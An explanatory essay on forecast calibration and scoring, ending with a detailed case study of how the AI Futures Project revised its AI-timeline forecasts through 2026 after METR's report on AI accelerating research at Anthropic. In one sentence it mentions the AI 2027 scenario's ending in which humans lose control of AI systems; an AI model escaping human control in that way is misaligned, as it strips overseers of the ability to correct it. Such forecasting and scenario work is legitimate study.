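The same arithmetic shows how often a sound forecast should move if it moves in small steps. Thomas Kwa's post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* considers a 50% forecast of whether humanity survives AI. If the forecast moves only in one-point steps, each step adds 0.0001 of movement, so the total takes an average of 2,500 steps to reach 0.25. Spread evenly over ten years, that is four or five steps a week. The data-centre forecast would need 1,600 steps, or about five a week for six years.

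Few people revise that often, but they can combine the steps. The next table assumes evidence arrives evenly over the six years. The typical change is the square root of the average squared change.

| Interval between revisions | Number of revisions | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| A week | 313 | 2.3 points |
| A month | 72 | 4.7 points |
| A quarter | 24 | 8.2 points |
| A year | 6 | 16.3 points |

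A forecast for 2032 can be sound even if it moves eight points between quarterly reviews, though many forecasters would probably find changes of that size surprisingly large.

The weak point is the assumption that evidence arrives evenly. In a reply to Kwa, a commenter named Lawrence notes that the number of steps is inversely proportional to the square of their size, so a 50% forecast moving in ten-point steps would reach 0% or 100% in an average of 25 steps. The average can also be misleading, because a 1% forecast needs 99 one-point steps on average but half the time reaches zero on the first.

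Lawrence's extreme case is a disaster that has a 50% chance of happening in the next ten years, is equally likely at any time in that period, and gives no warning. Until it happens, the forecast falls by about a tenth of a percentage point each week. The forecast changes by more than a point only in the week the disaster happens, so the expected number of weeks with a change that large is one half.

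The two later agreed that some models imply a one-point change in most weeks and others don't. Kwa's conclusion doesn't depend on equal steps, since a forecast with occasional ten-point jumps will still have many weeks with one-point changes if the jumps account for less than half of the total movement. They also agreed that someone who follows a subject closely will almost never go without evidence until the end of the forecast, and that nobody should aim for a one-point change every week.

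For the data-centre scenario, evidence will probably come late if no site can reach 3 gigawatts before 2031. Suppose the forecaster expects to resolve only a quarter of the uncertainty in the four years to the end of 2030. The expected movement over that period is then 0.04, equivalent to one 20-point swing, and a typical quarterly change is five points instead of eight. A forecaster who writes down this expectation in 2027 will have a better standard than the table for judging the early record.

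### Forecasts that drift one way

The movement test is poor at detecting a steady climb. If a forecast rises from 20% to 80% in steps of ten points, its movement is 0.06 and its uncertainty ends where it began, at 0.16. The excess movement is therefore 0.06, less than half of what the forecaster's swings between 20% and 40% produced. Yet six rises in a row might mean the forecaster was slow to accept something they could have foreseen.

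Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, describes this mistake in his own forecasts. He noticed that people became much more worried about an AI catastrophe each time a company released a better model, including people who had expected the improvement. He argues that someone who expects to be more worried, on average, after seeing future systems should be more worried now.

His example is GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it turns out "scary smart", and that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. The probability of catastrophe today should be 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the danger seems abstract while the model is still hypothetical, so a person might put the chance of catastrophe from a scary smart model at 20% and arrive at 18% overall. When such a model appears, they jump to 50%, although they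 had already thought it likely to appear.

Carlsmith published a report that put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. The report also gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then, so the 5% implied about an 8% risk if it did. He realised he expected to be considerably more frightened than an 8% risk would justify when actually facing such systems, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

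A forecaster can use the same exercise on the data-centre scenario. They imagine that it is 2029 and an operator has permits, a grid connection and a half-built hall, then ask what probability they would give. If they would give 70%, and they think such progress has a 40% chance, their forecast today must be at least 28%.

This works only if the later judgement will be better than the present one. Carlsmith gives the example of someone with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane but should not adopt that estimate in advance. He usually trusts his future self more because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he calls this a judgement call. If the old forecast was wrong, the forecaster should correct it at once, even if the correction makes the record look irrational.

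Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, argues that steady movement in one direction is weak evidence of irrationality. The most familiar case is a forecast that declines slowly as its deadline approaches, where the small chance of a jump to 100% balances the many small falls.

Lopsided changes are common even without a deadline effect. Lewis gives the example of a forecaster who put Emmanuel Macron's chance of re-election at 60% in early 2022. If Macron is the favourite, the next piece of evidence will probably favour him too. Good news might raise the forecast to 63% and bad news might lower it to 54%. For the average to stay at 60%, the rise must be twice as likely as the fall.

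Carlsmith accepts this and adds a case where the forecast will probably move away from the truth. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall, and one waterfall in ten is large enough to kill the passengers, so the risk of death is 8%. There will be a sign ahead if there is no waterfall. Most likely there is no sign and the risk rises to 10%, although the passengers will probably survive. They can therefore predict that their estimate will probably rise, but only by two percentage points. If it jumps to 50% when no sign appears, something was wrong with the 8%.

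Carlsmith and Lewis therefore agree that revisions can be more likely to go in one direction, as long as the average expected change is zero. Suppose the data-centre forecast rises by two points a year, from 20% to 30% in five years. A rational forecaster could produce this record up to two-thirds of the time. Each year would have to carry a 7–9% chance of news that cut the forecast to zero, such as a ban on giant sites, and the forecast would rise each year because that news hadn't come. The forecaster should look back at what could have lowered the forecast sharply in those years. If nothing could have, the starting forecast was too low or the revisions were too slow.

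Carlsmith also says that volatility is fine as long as the averages work out, but a reader points out in a comment on the essay that repeated swings quickly become implausible. A forecast of 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of rising to 30%, and a forecast of 30% has at most a seven-eighths chance of falling back to 20%. The probability of ten such round trips in a row is therefore below half a percent.

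With many forecasts, the simplest check for drift is the average change, counting rises as positive and falls as negative. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, forecasters started at 60% when the correct figure was 50%. With 100 records, checking the average change detected the error 52% of the time, compared with 6% for the movement test. Lewis suggests checking for slowness by comparing early and late forecasts with outcomes. If the early forecasts are well calibrated and later ones become increasingly underconfident, the forecaster is reacting too little.

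### Scoring the indicators

The forecaster can test accuracy, which none of these checks measures, by scoring forecasts for indicators that have already resolved. The forecaster gave the grid contract an overall chance of 36%, so at the end of 2027 the forecast's squared error is 0.41 if the contract appeared and 0.13 if it did not. One score is weak evidence, but a few dozen can reveal a habit of expecting too much or too little.

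Actual scores are a better check for overreaction than a forecaster's impression of having been ahead of the crowd. Lewis imagines ten events that the crowd correctly puts at 90% and an overconfident forecaster puts at 99%. Nine of the events happen, so the forecaster is closer to the truth nine times and may have watched the crowd move towards their view. But their error on the tenth event is large enough to make their average score worse than the crowd's, at 0.196 against 0.180 (lower is better).

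Epoch AI reviewed forecasts about AI progress in 2025 that 421 people had made in an AI Digest survey. Most of the respondents who worked in AI were fairly junior, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table shows some of the median forecasts. Where it gives two starting scores, the second includes OpenAI's o3, which arrived while the survey was open.

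| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
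| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents forecast most of the benchmarks well, but underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. An outdated starting figure explains only part of the revenue error. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

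The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The average squared error of those medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three decisions by one company are too few to judge the forecasters, but the results fit the pattern of weaker forecasts outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI attributes that pattern partly to a lack of good data on real-world effects.

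The Forecasting Research Institute found similar surprises when it scored the first 38 questions of its tournament on threats to humanity. On four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters had given them 10%. The largest surprise was an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had put at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the total was 0.01 million.

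The two groups were about equally accurate with all subjects combined. This is little help in choosing whom to trust on AI, because the result mixes subjects in which the groups erred in different directions. A forecaster should therefore score AI, energy and regulation separately.

A forecaster's score is also easier to interpret next to the score of a simple rule. Individual participants in the tournament did not beat two such rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, which suit these rules. The groups' median forecasts were much more accurate than those of individuals, but still did no better than extending the trend. If the data-centre forecaster can't beat the trend rule on next year's power figures, they should probably give it more weight in their forecasts.

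### Why a good short-run score may not carry over

The four AI results are evidence about who understood the pace of AI progress. The specialists gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65, but that would be valid only if the results were independent, and faster progress in language models contributed to all of them. Someone can also be right about the pace of progress but wrong about the danger, which depends in part on how well people can control the systems. This may be part of why short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk in the tournament.

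The AI Digest survey supports the same conclusion. People who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. Some people with long timelines agree with others about how fast benchmark scores will rise but consider the scores weaker evidence about real work, so accurate forecasts of next year's scores can't settle their disagreement.

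The score also tests only how well a forecaster predicted an indicator, while the long-run forecast depends on how well they interpreted it. The forecaster gave the grid contract a 60% chance if the scenario will come true and a 30% chance if it will not. A colleague who thinks the contract has nothing to do with the scenario might give 36% in both cases. Both give the contract an overall probability of 36%, so they get the same score whatever happens. But if the contract appears, the forecaster raises the scenario's probability from 20% to 33.3%, and the colleague leaves it at 20%. Only the outcome of the scenario, or of many similar ones, can test the interpretation.

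Shorter-term versions of the scenario can help with this. The forecaster could also predict whether any European site will reach 1 gigawatt by the end of 2028, and record how each contract and permit changes that forecast. Once several such questions have resolved, the forecaster can check whether the contracts were as informative as assumed. They would still have to judge whether the factors that get a site to 1 gigawatt would also get it to 3.

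The Forecasting Research Institute is collecting records that may eventually allow better tests. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a plan to examine what the most accurate forecasters of AI benchmarks believe about other topics. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a second round of the panel's answers to a summer 2025 question about how AI will affect society by 2040. That gives only one revision per person so far, and the panellists have all been reading much the same news, so it will take several more rounds to tell whether they are overreacting.

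## How one group revised its AI forecasts from 2025 to 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes its forecasts of AI progress with dates and reasons, so outsiders can check how it revises them. The group became widely known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In one of its endings, humans lose control of the AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group, and Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead work on its forecasts with him.

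Their forecasts cover several milestones that are easy to confuse:

- An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI so good that the company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
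- *AGI*, in the group's usage, is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The table shows medians, the dates by which each forecaster thought a milestone had a 50% chance of having arrived.

| Milestone | Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
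| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| AGI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

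### Later dates in 2025

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the reasons for the 2025 revisions. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median to the end of 2029 around the time of a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose arguments he largely accepted. By November he was saying "around 2030", because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

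Lifland's reasons had more to do with the group's models. In April 2025, two versions of its model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone related to the automated coder. He chose 2030 because the models might be flawed or leave something out, and added a year for AGI. In July he moved AGI to 2033 after correcting the model and seeing evidence that AI tools made programmers slower ("downlift"). In November he moved it to 2035 after early results from a new model.

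*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) reports that improvements to the model pushed its median for full coding automation back by three to five years. Most of this change therefore corrected the starting forecast, and it would have been a mistake to read it as news that AI had slowed down. The update's timing also looks unlucky in hindsight, because METR now dates the start of the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025.

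### Modes and medians in the press

Many news reports made the change look larger than it was. The *mode* of a forecast is the most likely year. When a milestone could arrive soon but might also take decades, the mode comes earlier than the median.

The most likely month and the median can be far apart, as in Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the automated coder. His 10%, 50% and 90% points were about 5, 15 and 44 months away, each roughly three times the one before. A lognormal distribution fits those figures well and peaks at about 7 months, which would make March 2027 the most likely month, though the median is November 2027.

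The year 2027 in the scenario's title was a mode, the single most likely year. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario, suggested at the time that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast case. Nine months later, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Guardian compared that "most likely" date with new dates in the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the new dates were May 2031 for AGI and July 2034 for ASI, a delay of about four years.

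The new dates were the defaults on the group's website. They weren't Kokotajlo's forecast, but came from a single run with every parameter set to Lifland's median, and the result of such a run can differ from the median of many runs. In a like-for-like comparison, Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved by less than three years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went further in November 2025, concluding in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was not coming in 2027. But a median of 2030 leaves a 50% chance of an earlier date. AI Futures Project is partly to blame for the confusion. It named its scenario after a mode and, as it admits, had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

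### Earlier dates in April 2026, and a small change in August

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, brought the automated-coder medians forward by well over a year, partly because of better data on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. Newer models also stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

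Kokotajlo also relaxed his requirement for an automated coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people three years, but after seeing Claude Opus 4.6 he reduced this to one year. A threefold reduction is about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling it brings the date forward by roughly six months, more than a third of his whole revision. That is a large change to base on an impression of one model, though the booming sales of coding agents also supported an earlier date.

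*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group's August forecast, added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. A third method used AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, and the group described its timelines as slightly shorter but not much changed. Halstead's median for the automated coder was January 2029.

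Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months as a compromise, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower than surveys of Anthropic's staff implied. The surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. With that figure, the same calculation gives November 2027.

### METR's report of 5 November

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It wanted to know whether the company's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing AI research.

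The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many tests. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year from then on. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

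Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

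Staff reported much larger effects. In informal polls described in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the strongest internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

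METR also found nothing likely to block further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check much of this because of Anthropic's redactions.

### The revision of 10 November

Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. They named METR's report as the biggest reason.

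The group first converted METR's findings into a figure their model could use. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has multiplied the speed of progress by about 1.7. This is a larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which more productive employees don't increase. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI reaches this effect about five months after November 2026.

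Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, the August version of the model assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, in which the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because most of the futures that reached 1.7 had been growing faster than that.

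The group also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the share of research tasks that AI performs at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
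| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| A simple model of AI improving AI, by the researcher Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |

The agreement among these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use the same index, surveys or automation figures, and nearly all of that data comes from Anthropic. If Anthropic's progress looks unusually fast for a temporary reason, most of the methods will be wrong for the same reason. However, most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make the dates earlier.

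Lifland and colleagues also tried to work out why their model's predictions had been so far off, but reached no firm conclusion. They sensibly did not simply adopt the filtered median of February 2027, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

### The likelihood ratio behind the revision

The group did not publish a likelihood ratio, but its August percentiles allow a rough estimate. Lifland gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030, which interpolates to roughly 20% by the end of 2027. A company that can replace all its researchers can presumably replace its programmers too, so he should have given a superhuman AI researcher at most a 20% chance by then. In November his median for a superhuman AI researcher fell in 2027, which implies at least a 50% chance by the end of that year.

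His odds rose from 0.25 to at least 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of at least 4. If his August probability was really 10%, the ratio was at least 9. Kokotajlo needed a smaller change to reach 50%. If his forecast for the superhuman AI researcher had the same shape as the one for the automated coder, he was at about 26% in August and needed a ratio of just under 3.

These ratios reflect everything the forecasters learned in under three months, as well as changes in their modelling, so METR's report explains only part of them.

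The 4% figure doesn't justify the revision by itself, since the strength of the evidence depends only on how much more likely the speed-up was in futures with a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 than in futures without one. Suppose the speed-up had a 4% chance overall and raised Lifland's probability of such a researcher by that date from 20% to exactly 50%. The speed-up would then have had a 10% chance in the first group of futures and a 2.5% chance in the second, a ratio of 4. That ratio seems modest, because anyone who expects AI to replace AI researchers within about a year should expect it to be speeding them up a lot already.

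Whether the speed-up really happened is much less certain. The next table shows how the figure of 1.7 depends on METR's two estimates.

| Total speed-up | If AI accounts for 80% of the extra | If AI accounts for 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 3.0 | 2.60 | 2.00 |

Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026, according to thezvi. A result at the low end of METR's range would not have surprised him.

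A forecaster who is unsure of METR's figure can average the forecasts they would make if it were right and if it were wrong, weighted by their confidence in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would go from 20% to 65% if the speed-up of 1.7 were certain, and would stay at 20% if the true figure were close to what they had expected. Their forecast should be 51.5% if they have 70% confidence in METR's figure, but about 45% if they have 55% confidence. People who read the report in much the same way could therefore end up on opposite sides of 50%.

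### A proportionate response to a surprise

Several other experts also made large revisions. Rodriguez reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and called the findings a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris now puts the chance that a company will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. These reactions don't independently confirm the AI Futures Project's revision, because both men were responding to the same report as the project, and the project had already been relying on Greenblatt's judgement.

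The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Allowing for this, the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. METR has said that it took the doubling more seriously because of the redacted evidence.

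Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier models, so Anthropic may have been catching up. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

Anthropic has since provided some support. It had promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its latest filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic says it has reached that point. The admission is more believable because it creates obligations for the company, but it is based largely on the same internal data that METR saw.

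### Late corrections and overreactions

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks many of these revisions were overdue. He asks what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress. He also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, but not far under.

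The published record supports part of the first criticism. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and a later one on Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7. METR got 1.9 mainly because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A forecaster who believed Anthropic's figures would have learned little from METR's report about the size of the acceleration.

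METR added a useful outside check and an estimate of AI's share. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. The risk report put it at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private numbers.

Forecasters had also considered a large acceleration earlier in the year and rejected it. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that such an effect would radically shorten its forecasts, but judged it very unlikely. In May, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). These may have been reasonable readings of poor evidence. METR's staff hadn't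 expected a substantial acceleration either.

The AI Futures Project looks slow mainly in hindsight. Its August forecast came before the two Anthropic documents, and it did not publish another until November, so the November revision was large partly because of the wait. Kokotajlo's choice of a five-month doubling time is better evidence of underreaction, because he had the faster figure and moved away from it partly in deference to people who also turned out to be too cautious.

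### Three forecasts for one milestone

The movement measure, the sum of squared changes in a probability, requires several forecasts of whether the same outcome will happen by the same date. The group's published medians don't directly give these probabilities. Kokotajlo's probability of an automated coder by the end of 2027 can be roughly reconstructed if his uncertainty had the same shape in January and April 2026 as in August.

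| Forecast made in | Median | Implied chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | 22% |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | 38% |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | 54% |

The movement is 0.051. A forecast that starts at 22% should move by 0.17 on average before it resolves, so his had made about 30% of its expected movement in just under a third of the time. His uncertainty rose by 0.077 over the same period, which makes the excess movement 0.128. The excess comes from two moves in the same direction, both mostly towards 50%. Three forecasts are too few to show a bias, and a rational forecaster who starts at 22% has up to a 41% chance of reaching 54% at some point.

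The reconstruction also shows that a small change in a median can mislead, because the probability of a particular outcome may change much more. The group described its August revision as slight, but it raised this forecast from 38% to 54%. That requires a likelihood ratio of 1.9, close to the ratio for the invented supply contract.

### Benchmarks and real work

Naam accepts that benchmark scores are rising quickly but doubts that they are good evidence of AI's ability to replace researchers. He estimates that AI agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take people about nine minutes. An estimate of that task length based on benchmarks was 41 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. In OpenAI's figures, the gap grew between June and October.

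He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Training compute is the only cause METR ruled out with any confidence, so the two findings can both be right. If they are, AI's share would be smaller than 80%.

Naam's figures are also compatible with METR's main result. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, and an assistant can be very useful even if it fails at many tasks it attempts alone. But a superhuman AI researcher has to work without people, so success on real tasks is more relevant to the group's forecast than the index is. This is a good reason to forecast a later date than the filtered model did.

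A hundredfold gap is a weaker reason to expect a long delay. As Naam acknowledges, it is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. The delay would be longer if performance on real work keeps growing more slowly than benchmark scores, as he expects. METR points to an opposite case in mathematics, where AI's test scores have not accelerated much but AI has begun solving famous open problems.

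OpenAI's data fit less well with a general acceleration. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to METR's main one, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. This may partly reflect timing, because OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index had already sped up in 2024. A few days later, the company published the sharp fall in its pretraining loss. Still, someone forecasting the whole industry should give Anthropic's doubling less weight than someone forecasting Anthropic should.

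### The redacted evidence

Some readers think the public evidence is too thin to justify a large revision. One sceptic quoted by Mother Jones said the report "is missing too much". METR largely agrees that the public evidence is thin. It wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

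Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would speed up competitors too and so increase the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

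METR also depends on Anthropic for access, though it takes no money from AI companies. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that someone who receives such an offer would have to withdraw from the project.

The likelihood ratio is still above 1, because METR's researchers saw the missing evidence and were free to publish conclusions that embarrassed the company, as they did about its August report. But the figure of 1.7 depends on the guess of 80%, and outsiders can't judge whether that guess is good. A forecaster outside Anthropic should therefore revise by less than one who had read the full report and found it convincing.

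### What later observations could settle

The next few Anthropic models will help distinguish between some of these explanations. The table shows how much the company's index would change over six months at each pace.

| What happens after October 2026 | Points per year | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|
| The old pace returns | 15 | 7.5 |
| Ord's reading is right and the new slope continues | 21 | 10.5 |
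| METR's estimated pace continues | 29 | 14.5 |
| AI speeds up progress further | more than 29 | more than 14.5 |

A gain of 8 points would be strong evidence against the November forecasts, but a gain of 12 would be largely inconclusive because one strong or weak model could easily account for the difference. Anthropic might also slow down on purpose, which the group's forecasts assume nobody will do.

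If Naam is right, the index will keep climbing while agents' success on real tasks inside AI companies lags behind. The most useful figure for the group's forecast is the share of research that AI does from start to finish. At Anthropic, that share rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of the speed-up. Similar investigations at OpenAI and Google would be better evidence, because the group would no longer be relying on one company's data.

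The group's next revisions will help show whether it underreacts or overreacts to news. If it is still underreacting, its dates should keep getting earlier even when the news is roughly what it expected. If it overreacted in November, its dates should drift back. Distinguishing either pattern from luck would require revisions by many forecasters.

The outcome may do little to settle whose judgement is better. Suppose the group gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and Mowshowitz gives it 40%. Whether or not it arrives, one of them will have given the result 1.5 times the probability that the other did, which is weak evidence of better judgement. People may also disagree about whether it has arrived, because the milestone depends on whether a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, and no company is likely to test that.
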